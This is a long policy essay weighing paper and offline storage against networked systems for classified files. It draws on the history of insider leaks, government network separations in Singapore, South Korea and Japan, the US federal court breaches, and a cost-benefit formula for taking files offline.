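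The bug reduced each keystroke to four bits, or 16 possible values. A Selectric has 44 character keys, so each value stood for nearly three keys on average. The bug also missed the space bar, which doesn't move the ball. NSA analysts concluded that the listeners had probably recovered the text using the statistics of language, much as a reader can guess a word with some letters missing. A language model would be very good at this, so a bug with cruder sensors might work today.

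The bugs worked from 1976 to 1984. They were hard to find because the bar looked normal from outside and the operators could switch them off when inspectors came. Some ran on batteries, so a manual typewriter with no power cord would not have been safe either. Typewriters are also loud, and neural networks can already identify which keys are pressed on a much quieter laptop from the sound.

Interest in typewriters revived after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the agency's surveillance in 2013. That July the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that Russia's Federal Guard Service, which protects the president, wanted to buy 20 electric typewriters for about 486,000 roubles, then roughly $15,000. An unnamed source linked the purchase to Snowden's disclosures and the WikiLeaks releases. The source said each machine's print had its own pattern, so investigators could trace a leaked page to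 the machine that typed it. There seems to be no public account of how the service used the typewriters or whether they prevented any leaks.

A year later Patrick Sensburg, who chaired the German parliament's inquiry into NSA surveillance, told a television interviewer that members were considering using non-electronic typewriters. Some of his colleagues thought the idea made the inquiry look ridiculous, and there is no sign that the committee came to rely on them. In December 2016 WikiLeaks published 2,420 documents from the inquiry. Police reportedly suspected someone inside parliament rather than a hacker, but they published no proof. The release does not appear to have included the most highly classified papers, which members had to read in a guarded room.

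### Insider leaks by medium

In October 1969, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the research institute RAND Corporation, began copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam about 7,000 pages long. He took them out of the building in batches, photocopied them page by page at night in an advertising agency, and returned them. This took months, whereas later leakers with access to computers could take far more in much less time.

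| Leaker | Method | Approximate volume | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg, 1969–71 | Photocopied paper files | 7,000 pages | Months |
| Vasili Mitrokhin, KGB archivist, 1972–84 | Copied paper files by hand | Notes on many thousands of files | 12 years |
| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst, 2010 | Wrote SIPRNet files to discs | 750,000 documents | A few months |
| Snowden, 2013 | Copied files from NSA networks | Up to 1.5 million documents, by a disputed congressional estimate | Months |
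| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard, 2022–23 | Typed out text, then photographed printed pages | Hundreds of pages | About a year |

The volumes aren't strictly comparable, because a document may be one page or 100, and the estimate for Snowden may include files he never gave to anyone. But the difference is still very large. The files Manning took included about 250,000 diplomatic cables, containing 261 million words. Printed at 500 words a page, the cables would fill about 520,000 sheets and weigh about 2.6 tonnes, but as text files they fit on a memory card.

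Paper limits how much a thief can take at once, which makes searches at the exit more effective. At 400 sheets a briefcase, Ellsberg's 7,000 pages would need 18 trips. If guards search one person in five every day and always find what they are looking for, the chance of getting away with all 18 trips is

0.8<sup>18</sup> ≈ 2%.

Someone who takes everything on one memory card gets past the same guards 80% of the time. But few offices search people that often. The one-year order the Department of the Air Force renewed in August 2025 called for searches only once a quarter, and suggested stopping every third or fifth person over a period of an hour or more. If guards search one person in five on one evening a quarter, or one in 65 working days, they have about a 5% chance of catching somebody who makes 18 trips.

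Paper's bulk makes it hard to steal in quantity, but a phone camera removes most of that protection. At three seconds a page, a person could photograph 7,000 pages in under six hours without taking any out of the room. Paper therefore limits the size of a leak only where people can't bring in cameras. The Air Force's searches cover forbidden devices as well as documents.

Paper also leaves fewer automatic traces than computer files. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news website. Computer records showed that only six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had been in email contact with the website. If the report had circulated only on paper and been kept in a safe, investigators would have had to start with everyone who could open the safe.

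Teixeira worked with both computers and paper. Time reported that superiors repeatedly told him off for reading and taking notes on intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. He posted typed-out extracts on Discord, a chat platform. According to an FBI affidavit, he began to fear that colleagues would catch him copying text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. The photographs included pages marked Secret and Top Secret, Federal News Network reported. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

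Printing from a network is probably the worst arrangement for stopping insiders. Teixeira could choose from everything his account could reach, and once he had a page in his bag, no computer recorded where it went. A thief with access to one safe can take only what is in it. Figures for leaks "on paper" usually combine printouts with files that have never been on a network, although those files are much less exposed.

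### The dispute over ending paper

McMahon and Schellhammer, both former intelligence officers, want the government to stop using paper wherever possible. They estimate that nearly 1,000 classified pages left secure buildings in a handful of recent cases, including the Discord leak and the documents at the homes of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mike Pence. Winner told the FBI that there was "little to no security on documents". They argue that searching everyone at every government building would be impractical, and that lost pages can sit in a garage for years before they reach the press or a foreign intelligence service. They would replace paper with tablets and phones that show classified information without storing it, on networks that check each user's identity several times and track what they read.

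Tom Jackson, a US Army counterintelligence agent, replied on the same website that people leak through every medium. He agrees that the intelligence agencies should give up paper, but doubts this would reduce leaks much. One source that McMahon and Schellhammer cited contained 11 cases of mishandled information, and the person relied solely on printing in only four. The others involved handwritten notes, electronic media or a mixture. Mariam Thompson, a military linguist who passed secrets to Hezbollah, copied them by hand from a screen, and two soldiers in other cases gave away information from memory.

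Jackson would enforce existing rules through random bag checks and regular reviews of printer logs, which he thinks would very likely have prevented or detected two of the long-running thefts. He also wants AI to learn normal printing patterns and detect when someone retypes classified text on an unclassified computer. Detecting retyped text would work on Teixeira's early method but not on handwritten notes in a notebook.

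Jackson seems right about motive, but the medium limits how much a determined person can take. Thompson, with a pen, and the soldiers, relying on memory, could not have taken 250,000 cables. McMahon and Schellhammer are right that leakers are easier to catch on networks, though in Winner's and Teixeira's cases the network records mostly helped investigators after the secrets had leaked.

The exchange grew out of the Discord leak, so it is mainly about insiders. A tablet that stores nothing has to fetch every document from a network, and an intruder who takes over the network can fetch them too. That risk was reasonable to accept when such intruders were rare and slow, but it is greater now that an AI model can take over a small hardened network in less than a day.

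### Human spies and offline secrets

If hackers can't reach a file, a foreign intelligence service has to find somebody who can. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that AI will make human spies more valuable, partly for this reason.

His first argument is that as AI makes it cheap to collect and analyse satellite pictures and intercepted messages, every major country will be able to do it well, and none will gain much advantage from it. The advantage will come from scarcer information that machines can't collect, such as a leader's intentions or the contents of an air-gapped system. This also applies to rivals spying on the United States, who will gain more by recruiting somebody with the combination to a safe as the country moves more of its secrets into safes.

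Mulligan also expects AI to flood electronic channels with convincing fakes. In one of his examples, a country makes ten fake phone calls for every real one that would interest a foreign spy. An intercepted call then has a 1 in 11 chance of being real, and an eavesdropper may need a human source to identify the real ones.

The third argument is that meeting in person or using a dead drop (a package left in a hidden place for someone to collect) becomes more useful if deepfakes make voices and video untrustworthy, or if AI weakens encryption. A courier known to the recipient offers a government the same protection against a fake message. In March, Mulligan treated a break in encryption as a theoretical possibility. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December strengthen this part of his case, though neither company has shown that it can read classified traffic.

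However, AI also makes spying in person riskier. Cameras and small drones can follow a suspected intelligence officer all day, and software can search months of recordings for the moment when two people's paths crossed. Mulligan thinks this surveillance has limits, because a security service can't check every paper cup on the pavement for a hidden memory card when nearly all of them are litter. But it can check every cup that a known spy drops, so he expects officers without diplomatic cover to become more important. Foreign spies in Washington face similar problems, so moving a secret into a safe still makes it slower and riskier to steal.

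Recruiters may also get better at persuasion. Mulligan suggests that a model could study a person's social media and earlier conversations and advise an officer on what to say. A foreign service could use such a model to find the unhappiest people who work near a safe. He summarised the case for human sources in a short article for RAND in June, but he argues for what intelligence services should do and offers little evidence of what they already do. As an office's paper files become harder to reach by other means, the people with access to them need closer attention.

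### Stolen pages and AI

Reading thousands of photographed pages used to take weeks. At a page a minute, the Pentagon Papers would take about 117 hours, or three working weeks. An AI model can now transcribe photographed pages, including much handwriting, translate them and search them for a name within minutes. It will make mistakes on poor photographs, but a spy can check the few passages that matter against the original images. Keeping secrets on paper therefore still makes them harder to steal in bulk, but no longer makes them much harder to use once photographed.

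Models can also combine pages that different people stole at different times. A model might identify a human source from a travel receipt, a page from a desk diary and a list of room bookings, even if none of them includes the source's name.

An old cipher, such as one that replaces each letter with another or shuffles the order of the letters, is now unlikely to protect handwritten notes. In October 2026 AFP reported that people had used AI to solve historical ciphers.

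One hand method remains secure. In a one-time pad, the writer adds a random letter to each letter of the message, using a list of random letters as long as the message itself, and both sides destroy the list after use. A five-letter word has

26<sup>5</sup> = 11,881,376

possible keys, and each key produces a different result. One of them gives NORTH and another gives SOUTH, and nothing in the coded word shows which is right. A more intelligent codebreaker has no advantage because there is no pattern to find. The method fails when people get careless. Soviet officials used some pads twice in the 1940s, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. Pads are also tedious, so they suit a source's name better than a 40-page assessment.

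AI could also help trace leaked pages. If an office has two ways of wording each of four sentences, it can produce 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of a document and give each reader a different one. A photograph showing all four sentences then identifies the copy. A model can easily write versions that mean exactly the same thing, which is tedious for a person, but if the secret is supposed to stay on paper, the model would have to run on a standalone computer. A careful leaker can defeat this method by having another model reword the text before publishing it.

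### The cost of keeping paper

Checking, carrying and counting paper records is manageable for a few hundred documents, but the Pentagon's backlog is far larger. ExecutiveGov reported that it was about 140 million pages. Printed single-sided, those pages would weigh about 700 tonnes and fill more than 9,000 five-drawer safes, assuming each safe holds 15,000 sheets.

Inventories would take even more staff time in the long run. If the average document has 20 pages, the backlog contains 7 million documents. Having two people each spend a minute checking every document once a year would take about 233,000 working hours, enough to occupy 130 full-time staff. The rules don't require this for the whole backlog, since much of it is probably below Top Secret, but giving ordinary files the same care as the port assessment would take that much work.

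The manual also requires offices to plan for fires, natural disasters and enemy attacks. It suggests measures such as storing less paper, keeping electronic backups elsewhere, and moving files to removable media to reduce their bulk. These are sensible ways to avoid losing the information, but each electronic copy is another thing a thief could take. At 100 kilobytes a page, a scan of all 140 million pages would fit on one 14-terabyte hard drive, which someone could carry out of the building in a coat pocket.

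## Governments that took information off their networks

Several governments have moved files off a network or cut a network off from the internet, most of them after a theft. The files were mainly court papers, health records and personal data, which are sensitive but not classified. There is no well-documented public case of a government moving a large body of classified files from a closed network to paper. The cases are therefore better evidence of the burden isolation places on an office than of how well it would protect secrets on SIPRNet.

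### Sealed filings in the American courts

American federal courts keep their case files on a system called CM/ECF, and the public reads them through a website called PACER. Judges seal some filings to hide them from the public, such as a warrant that agents have not yet used or a defendant's agreement to help prosecutors. Until 2021, most sealed documents were stored on the same system as public ones.

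In January 2021, a few weeks after news of the SolarWinds hack, the U.S. federal judiciary disclosed an apparent breach of its electronic filing system, CM/ECF. According to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021), courts would accept "highly sensitive documents" only on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and would store them on a standalone computer. James Duff, then secretary of the judiciary's policy-making body, acknowledged that this would burden the courts but thought the risk to the files justified it.

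The judiciary deliberately kept the category narrow in 2021. It suggested that most other sealed papers could stay on CM/ECF, including those about defendants' cooperation in most criminal cases. Those papers were therefore still within reach when hackers breached the system again four years later, and they were among the ones that worried officials most. Politico's *Cartels may be able to target witnesses after major court hack* (2025) reported fears that drug cartels would use stolen files to find cooperating witnesses. It isn't clear that any cartel has the files. Politico's sources thought so, but two people told Bloomberg Law for *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) that they did not think cartels were behind the breach.

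The hackers got in without advanced methods, using stolen login details and a flaw in an outdated server, and had access for years, according to Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025). They searched specifically for sealed records. Investigators found evidence that they belonged to a Russian state-sponsored group. The courts began to introduce multifactor authentication, a basic protection against stolen passwords, only in May 2025.

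After 2021, some prosecutors used paper more widely, delivering search warrants by hand when the warrants might reveal a source. *Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that former Justice Department officials said this helped but did not remove the risk, because the filing system was so large and the cases so complex. A paper warrant gives little protection if someone later files a motion online that describes it.

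Classified evidence seems to have fared better. Politico reported that courts don't keep it on CM/ECF and typically hold it as physical documents, and there is no public sign that the hackers got any. This is the closest the episode comes to testing paper storage for classified material, but the test was easy to pass because breaking into an electronic filing system doesn't give hackers access to paper documents.

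More than a dozen of the 94 district courts tightened their rules in the summer of 2025. The federal court in eastern Virginia, which hears many national security cases, ordered lawyers to file all sealed documents on paper. In *Procedures for the Filing of Sealed Documents* (2025), its chief judge called this the best way to protect the system while keeping public records open. According to Polantz and Graef's *Federal courts go old school to paper filings after hack to key system* (2025), Miami's court wanted confidential filings in a plain envelope marked "SEALED DOCUMENT", and Brooklyn's set up a separate online system.

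These orders protected new filings. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* (2025) that their effect on sealed records already in the system was unclear. Some courts searched their uploaded files for papers to remove, which can protect those papers from later intruders but can't recover copies already taken.

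The strictest rules did not last long. In September 2025 the courts' central office introduced a system that lets lawyers file sealed documents electronically but lets nobody open them electronically afterwards. Maryland's court returned to electronic filing after less than two months of paper, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). The federal court in central Illinois now accepts sealed documents electronically, but it mails most of them to the parties on paper and charges for extra copies, according to its *Procedures for Access and Management of Sealed Documents* (2025).

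The narrower rule from 2021 is still in use. In October 2025, the federal court in western Wisconsin reissued its version, which covers any document whose disclosure would undermine an active criminal investigation, put someone in extreme danger or cause significant economic damage (*Regarding the Filing, Service, and Management of Highly Sensitive Documents*).

The public also lost some access. PACER often replaced a document with a one-page notice telling readers to contact the court, and charged them to download the notice. For *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025), a Court Watch reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for documents that judges had since unsealed. Half uploaded the right document, and the other half never replied. The documents had stayed offline because the courts had no standard procedure for putting unsealed papers back online, not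 because anyone had hidden them deliberately.

The courts plan to use paper only temporarily. They are replacing CM/ECF at a cost of $700 million to $800 million over six years, and planned to start moving documents, especially sensitive ones, to a "highly secure cloud environment" in 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026).

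Paper is also a useful fallback when a network fails. On 30 November 2026 the clerk's office for the state courts in Cook County, which includes Chicago, suspended electronic filing after a cyber incident and switched to paper (Bott, 2026, *Cyber Incident Forces Paper Filings In Cook County Courts*). Five days later it was due to resume using its electronic case management system, although electronic filing was still down.

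### Singapore's second devices

In 2016 Singapore decided to stop civil servants from browsing the web on their work computers. The change affected about 100,000 machines, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore public servants' computers to have no internet access next year* (2016). Officials could still browse on a phone, a tablet or a separate terminal with no access to government email. The government called this "internet surfing separation". It cut off browsing but did not create an air gap.

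Singapore adopted the policy because of repeated attacks rather than one disaster. David Koh, who ran the country's Cyber Security Agency, said more than 16 attacks had got past the network's outer defences in a year, according to Tenable's *Singapore Unplugs*. He wanted to stop attackers from using the web to plant malware and send data out.

Public hospitals were not included. In 2018 hackers copied the personal details of about 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, a public healthcare group, and repeatedly looked for the prime minister's records. Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean said that the government "could and should have" separated the hospitals too. He told an engineering conference that intruders had many thousands of users to target because the hospitals' computers were connected (The Online Citizen, 2018, *SingHealth fiasco*).

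Hackers robbed the part of the public sector that was still connected, but the official inquiry found that the theft was "not inevitable" even with the connection, so this is not a clean natural experiment. MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019) lists missed warning signs, poorly trained staff and technical weaknesses, many of which SingHealth and its IT provider could have fixed beforehand. Better passwords and a quicker response might have stopped the hackers with much less disruption for patients.

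SingHealth cut off web browsing on 20 July 2018, a day after investigators saw new malicious activity, and the investigators detected none afterwards. This is some evidence that disconnection can shut out an intruder who is already inside, although technicians were also rebuilding servers and blocking the attackers' addresses. The hackers had taken the patient data about two weeks before the disconnection.

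Other public hospitals followed within days, and problems soon appeared. The *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019) from Singapore's Ministry of Health mentions difficulties with emergency care, prescriptions and appointments. Some hospitals had no stroke specialists and relied on internet video calls to the National Neuroscience Institute, a kind of dependency that few offices would discover from a network diagram. A delay in these calls could harm a patient, so the government had to install a dedicated line to keep them going.

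The hospitals then tested a "virtual browser", which opens a web page on a tightly controlled server and sends the user only a picture of it. Malicious code in the page therefore has much less chance of reaching the work computer. The health minister compared this to opening a letter in a decontamination room and showing the recipient a photograph of it. File conversion in a cross-domain guard is similar.

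The civil service adopted similar technology in November 2020. The Straits Times' *Most S'pore public servants will have secure Internet access* (2020) reports that of 146,000 public servants, 108,000 got web access back on their work laptops, 18,000 who handled classified information had to keep using a separate device, and 20,000 had never been under the restriction. About 86% of the public servants Singapore had restricted therefore regained this access within roughly four years. In *Secure Internet Surfing*, GovTech, the government's technology agency, now calls the original policy a "last-resort measure" that "impeded productivity".

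### South Korea's separate networks

South Korea began separating government networks from the internet in the late 2000s, after hackers broke into several state agencies. Under rules from the National Intelligence Service (NIS), which oversees the security of public bodies, officials did their work on an internal network and used a second computer, or a virtual one, to go online. The threat from North Korean hackers helped keep the policy in place for more than 15 years.

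In 2016 hackers broke into the South Korean military's internal network, and the government blamed North Korea. The rules required this network to be kept separate from the internet, but a contractor had left a server at a defence data centre connected to both, so the hackers didn't need an infected flash drive or a covert channel to get in. Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament, later said the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including plans for a war with the North.

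Remote working created another way in, because anyone with an employee's credentials can reach a network that the employee can reach from home. In October 2025 the NIS disclosed that hackers had stolen officials' digital certificates, logged in through the government's remote-work system and read documents on an internal system for almost three years. Hackers also used stolen login details to get into the American courts' systems, where they stayed for years.

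By then the NIS was already loosening the rules, partly because officials on a separated network couldn't easily use commercial cloud services or AI models. It announced the reform in September 2024 and published the first full guidelines a year later, under the name National Network Security Framework. Agencies now grade their information and systems as Classified, Sensitive or Open, and apply controls based on the grade. For example, an official drafting a public leaflet might use an online AI model, while defence and diplomatic secrets are subject to much stricter controls.

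Matching protection to sensitivity is more sensible than protecting all information equally, but it relies on agencies to grade information correctly. A wrongly graded file used to stay on the internal network, but under the new system an official may paste it into a commercial AI service. American agencies frequently make marking errors, which is a reason for concern.

### Japan's three layers

In May 2015 staff at the Japan Pension Service opened emails containing malware, and hackers stole about 1.25 million records from shared folders on an office network connected to the internet. Staff had copied the personal data there from the main pension database because the database was on an isolated system that was too inconvenient for everyday work. The hackers did not get into the database itself.

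The ministry responsible for local government then told Japan's nearly 1,800 prefectures and municipalities to divide their networks into three layers. The first holds residents' records linked to My Number, the national identity number. The second is for internal administration and connects to a closed network shared by local governments. The third is for the web and outside email. Most local governments had made the change by 2017, with about ¥25 billion in national subsidies.

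Staff now had to switch between computers or screens, and files from the internet had to be cleaned before they could enter the administrative layer. The ministry reported a large drop in security incidents, but no comparable group of municipalities stayed connected, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the layers. It also found that the arrangement hindered cloud services, online applications and working from home.

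In 2020 the ministry began letting municipalities put most of their work computers on the internet layer if they added stronger monitoring. A later revision let municipalities that kept the original layout connect directly to approved cloud services. Residents' records stayed in their own layer.

Even that layer has to exchange data with the outside world. In 2022 a contractor for the city of Amagasaki copied the personal data of all the city's roughly 460,000 residents to a flash drive for work on benefit payments, then went drinking and lost the bag containing it. The drive was encrypted and was found a few days later, and there is no sign that anybody read it. But the loss put more people at risk than many hacks do, and the city's network defences could not have prevented it.

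### The Pentagon's Orders Book

The removal of files from the Secretary of Defense Orders Book in 2026 did involve classified information. *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* (Lamothe and Horton, 2026) reports that the book comes out twice a month and shows where American ships, units and weapons are and which are available. Generals and admirals also use it to "non-concur", or record their objections to an order while still carrying it out.

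On 30 August the Washington Post reported that several senior officers had used the Orders Book to warn against prolonging large-scale operations against Iran. Within days, the Pentagon had removed decades of its documents from a web portal on SIPRNet, according to three people familiar with the matter. A spokesman declined to discuss the change but did not dispute it. The Pentagon hasn't said whether it moved the documents to a higher-level network, put them in offline storage or made them unavailable altogether.

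A former defence official told Lamothe and Horton that commanders' staffs need the book for urgent decisions. For example, if the Pentagon sends aircraft from one command to another, people have to redirect fuel, weapons and supplies quickly. The official expected this work to become slower and harder but not impossible. There is no public account yet of an operation that suffered.

The benefit depends on where the documents went. If n people can open a file and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

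1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose p is one in 100,000 and everyone with an account can open the book. The user counts for SIPRNet and JWICS in the table are unofficial, and the figure for a small group with access to a safe is invented.

| Where the book is | People who can open it | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRNet | 500,000 | 99% |
| JWICS | 200,000 | 86% |
| Safes | 1,000 | 1% |

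Real portals restrict access further, and some readers have much stronger motives to leak than others. Still, moving a file from one very large network to another does little to prevent insider leaks if most users of each network can open it. Limiting the file to a few readers helps far more, and an agency can do that either with strict network permissions or with a safe. The people who spoke to the Post may also have been senior enough to keep their access wherever the book was kept.

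### The cost of not sharing

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report gives the best-known account of what happens when agencies share too little information. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa, and in March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have either man put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11.

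When the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar, an agent working on a criminal case asked to join the search. FBI headquarters refused, citing rules that kept intelligence apart from criminal investigations. The commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. This seems to be a common problem with complicated restrictions, because officials who aren't sure whether they are allowed to share something can avoid trouble by withholding it. The commission found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much and got little reward for sharing.

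These failures came more from habits, rules and misjudgements than from a lack of network connections between agencies, and nobody can know whether better sharing would have stopped the attacks. They do show a drawback of locking information away that is easy to miss. A file kept only in a safe doesn't appear when somebody in another agency searches for a name, and people can't ask for a file they don't know exists. A planner who needs the Orders Book knows to ask for it, but the FBI agents didn't know what the CIA had.

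Courts make paper filings easier to find by listing them on the electronic docket. An August 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota, for example, requires the clerk to enter a placeholder when a lawyer files a document on paper, so people can see that the document exists and whom to ask for it. An intelligence agency could list its offline files in the same way, but an intruder who read the list would learn which safes to target. An entry could also reveal a secret by itself, for example by showing that the CIA holds a file on a particular general.

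The commission wanted agencies to be able to search one another's databases, with secrets protected by an approach that "controls access to the data, not access to the whole network". Agencies widened access faster than they built those controls. Manning could copy so many diplomatic cables in 2010 because the State Department shared them over SIPRNet, though probably few were relevant to a junior Army analyst's work.

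After WikiLeaks began publishing the cables that November, the State Department cut SIPRNet users off from its cable database. This limited what another insider could take, but people who had been using the cables properly also lost access. Removing the Orders Book had the same effects 16 years later.

### How long the separations lasted

| Case | Trigger | What changed | Main cost | Did it last? |
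|---|---|---|---|---|
| US courts, most sensitive filings, 2021 | Breach of the filing system | Paper and standalone computers | Delivery by hand | Yes |
| Some US courts, all sealed filings, 2025 | Second breach | Paper only | Slower access for lawyers and the public | Under two months in Maryland |
| Singapore's civil service, 2016–17 | Repeated attacks | Browsing on separate devices | Lost productivity | Until 2020 for most; longer for classified work |
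| South Korea's government, late 2000s | Hacking of state agencies | Separate internal networks | Little use of cloud services or AI | More than 15 years, now looser |
| Japan's local governments, 2015–17 | Pension data theft | Three network layers | Harder online and remote work | Yes for residents' records; looser for other work since 2020 |
| Pentagon Orders Book, 2026 | Leak to the press | Files removed from SIPRNet | Slower planning, according to a former official | Not known |

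The narrow separations have mostly outlasted the broad ones. Courts still take their most sensitive filings on paper, Japan still keeps its residents' records separate, and Singapore kept its strictest rule for about one in seven of the people it originally covered. One likely reason is that the inconvenience grows with the number of people affected, while much of the potential harm comes from a small share of the files. But a narrow rule can also last because few people notice it, even if it protects the wrong files. The courts' original rule left out many cooperating witnesses.

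Staff in classified offices already put up with much of what annoyed civil servants in Singapore and Seoul, such as second computers and no web browsing at their desks. Moving their files from a closed network to a safe would also take away search, email and shared databases. The Orders Book is probably a better guide to the effects of that loss than any of the foreign cases, but the evidence on it so far is one former official's prediction.

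The foreign cases are also a poor guide to the benefit of isolation today, because these governments acted before any AI model could take over a hardened test network in less than a day. Singapore and Japan relaxed their rules in 2020, and South Korea announced its reform in 2024. They were weighing the inconvenience of a second laptop against the threat from human hackers, who are slower and fewer than AI systems. The inconvenience hasn't changed, but the networks that officials judged safe enough to reconnect now face a stronger attacker.

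## Choosing what to take offline

Narrow separations have mostly lasted longer than broad ones, so an agency has to choose carefully which secrets to keep offline. Classification levels are a poor guide because officials mark so many documents wrongly. It is better to judge files by their own properties, which in practice an office would do for groups of similar files, such as all its records on human sources, since nobody has time to assess millions of documents one by one.

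### What to look at in a file

| Property | Offline storage suits it if | A network suits it if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if stolen | A source could die or a weapon could become useless | The agency would be embarrassed |
| Years it must stay secret | 25 or more | A week |
| Number of readers | A dozen | Thousands |
| How often it changes | Once a year | Every hour |
| Need for search | Readers know which file they want | Readers look for a name across many files |
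| Need in an emergency | Readers can wait a day | Someone far away needs it within minutes |
| Open material | Nothing public gives it away | Outsiders could work it out anyway, so a safe adds little |

Small yearly risks add up for secrets that have to last. A file with a 2% chance of theft each year has a 40% chance of theft over 25 years, compared with 12% if the yearly chance is 0.5%. Long-lived secrets are also the most exposed to an adversary who records encrypted traffic now and decrypts it later.

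Paper is expensive to keep up to date when the information changes often. If 12 offices hold copies of a list that changes every working day, couriers have to make about 3,000 deliveries a year. In an emergency, a commander abroad can't wait for a courier, but can still read a printed plan from their own safe when the network is down.

### The rule and two invented files

An agency should move a file offline when the theft losses it expects to avoid each year are greater than the extra cost of handling the file plus the value of the use that readers lose. In symbols, it should move the file if

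(p<sub>online</sub> − p<sub>offline</sub>) × H > n × h × w + C.

The two p's are the yearly chances of theft, H is the harm from a theft, n is the number of readers, h is the hours each reader loses per year, and w is the cost of an hour. C covers everything else, such as couriers and late decisions.

File A might describe the weaknesses of a missile-defence radar, and File B might be a Secret training manual. To keep the sums simple, C is zero for both.

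| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if stolen | $500 million | $5 million |
| Yearly theft risk online | 2% | 5% |
| Yearly theft risk offline | 0.5% | 1% |
| **Expected loss avoided per year** | **$7.5 million** | **$0.2 million** |
| Readers | 12 | 20,000 |
| Hours each reader loses per year | 200 | 50 |
| Cost of an hour | $150 | $100 |
| **Cost of moving it, per year** | **$0.36 million** | **$100 million** |

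Moving File A offline avoids an expected loss of $500 million × (2% − 0.5%) = $7.5 million and costs 12 × 200 × $150 = $360,000. The benefit is about 21 times the cost for File A, but only 1/500 of the cost for File B.

AI attackers enter the calculation through the online risk. Each reader of File A loses $30,000 worth of time a year, so the move pays for itself with up to

$7.5 million ÷ $30,000 = 250 readers.

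If AI doubles the online risk to 4% and doesn't change the offline risk, the loss avoided rises to $17.5 million and the break-even rises to about 583 readers. Both more than double because the gap between the two risks grows from 1.5 percentage points to 3.5.

File B would not be worth putting on paper however capable AI attackers become. Even if theft from the network were certain, going offline would avoid losses of only $4.95 million a year, about a twentieth of the cost.

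AI also affects the other side of the inequality, because readers who have a model to search and summarise files on the network lose more when a file moves to a safe. Suppose File A's readers would lose 400 hours each instead of 200. With the online risk at 4%, the break-even is then about 292 readers, not much more than the original 250. Better AI is therefore not automatically a reason to use paper, and an agency that considers only how AI helps attackers will move too much material offline.

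### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody knows whether the online risk for a real file is 2% or 0.2%. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made one of the most careful attempts at such estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack. For one, ransomware against a small company, they asked nine security experts, who disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. For the other eight, they used AI models to simulate experts. Where they could compare the two groups, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

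The simulated experts' estimates also implied that the AI systems of late 2025 would reduce the risk of espionage by the most capable states, because clumsy tools would hinder skilled spies. This result is weak evidence about today's risk, because it came partly from how the simulated experts set their uncertainty ranges and because AI systems have improved greatly since. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

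Fortunately, many decisions don't need exact numbers. An official can divide the cost of moving a file by the harm from its theft, which gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the move. For File A this is

$0.36 million ÷ $500 million = 0.072 percentage points,

or one theft prevented in about 1,400 years. The assumed reduction was 1.5 points, so it could be 20 times too high and File A would still belong in a safe. File B would need a reduction of 2,000 percentage points, which is impossible.

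The estimates matter for borderline files. If File A had 200 readers, it would need a reduction of 1.2 points, which is close to the assumed 1.5. For such cases, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and the group discusses its disagreements before anyone combines the answers. If the decision is the same at both ends of the range, the group doesn't need a more precise estimate.

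**Insiders.** A spy could recruit any reader of a paper file, so the offline risk grows with the number of readers. Suppose File A's 0.5% offline risk is a fixed 0.26 points plus 0.02 points for each of its 12 readers. If the online risk stays at 2%, the break-even falls from 250 readers to about 67. That is probably too pessimistic, because additional readers could also leak the file from a network. If each one adds the same risk in both places, the gap stays at 1.5 points and the break-even returns to 250. The actual figure depends on whether an insider does more damage with paper, which leaves fewer traces but is harder to steal in bulk.

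**Emergencies.** Salaries understate the cost of lost use when a late answer could be disastrous. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis in which waiting for File A would cost $100 million. That adds $10 million a year to C, which is more than the $7.5 million the safe saves. An agency might avoid most of this cost by keeping a second copy where the crisis is likely, but it would then have to guard two safes.

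**Harms without a price.** How much is a human source's life worth? Officials can avoid answering directly by working out what they would be paying. If File A held one source's name, spending $360,000 a year to cut the risk by 1.5 points would amount to

$360,000 ÷ 0.015 = $24 million

for each death prevented. American regulators typically value preventing a death at a little over $10 million, so on that basis alone the file would stay online. But those values are meant for small risks spread across the public. A source has relied on the government's promise of protection, and other sources may stop talking if the government breaks it. It would be reasonable for an agency to put all such names offline without doing the sum, provided that it keeps the list of exceptions short.

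### Secrets that outsiders can work out

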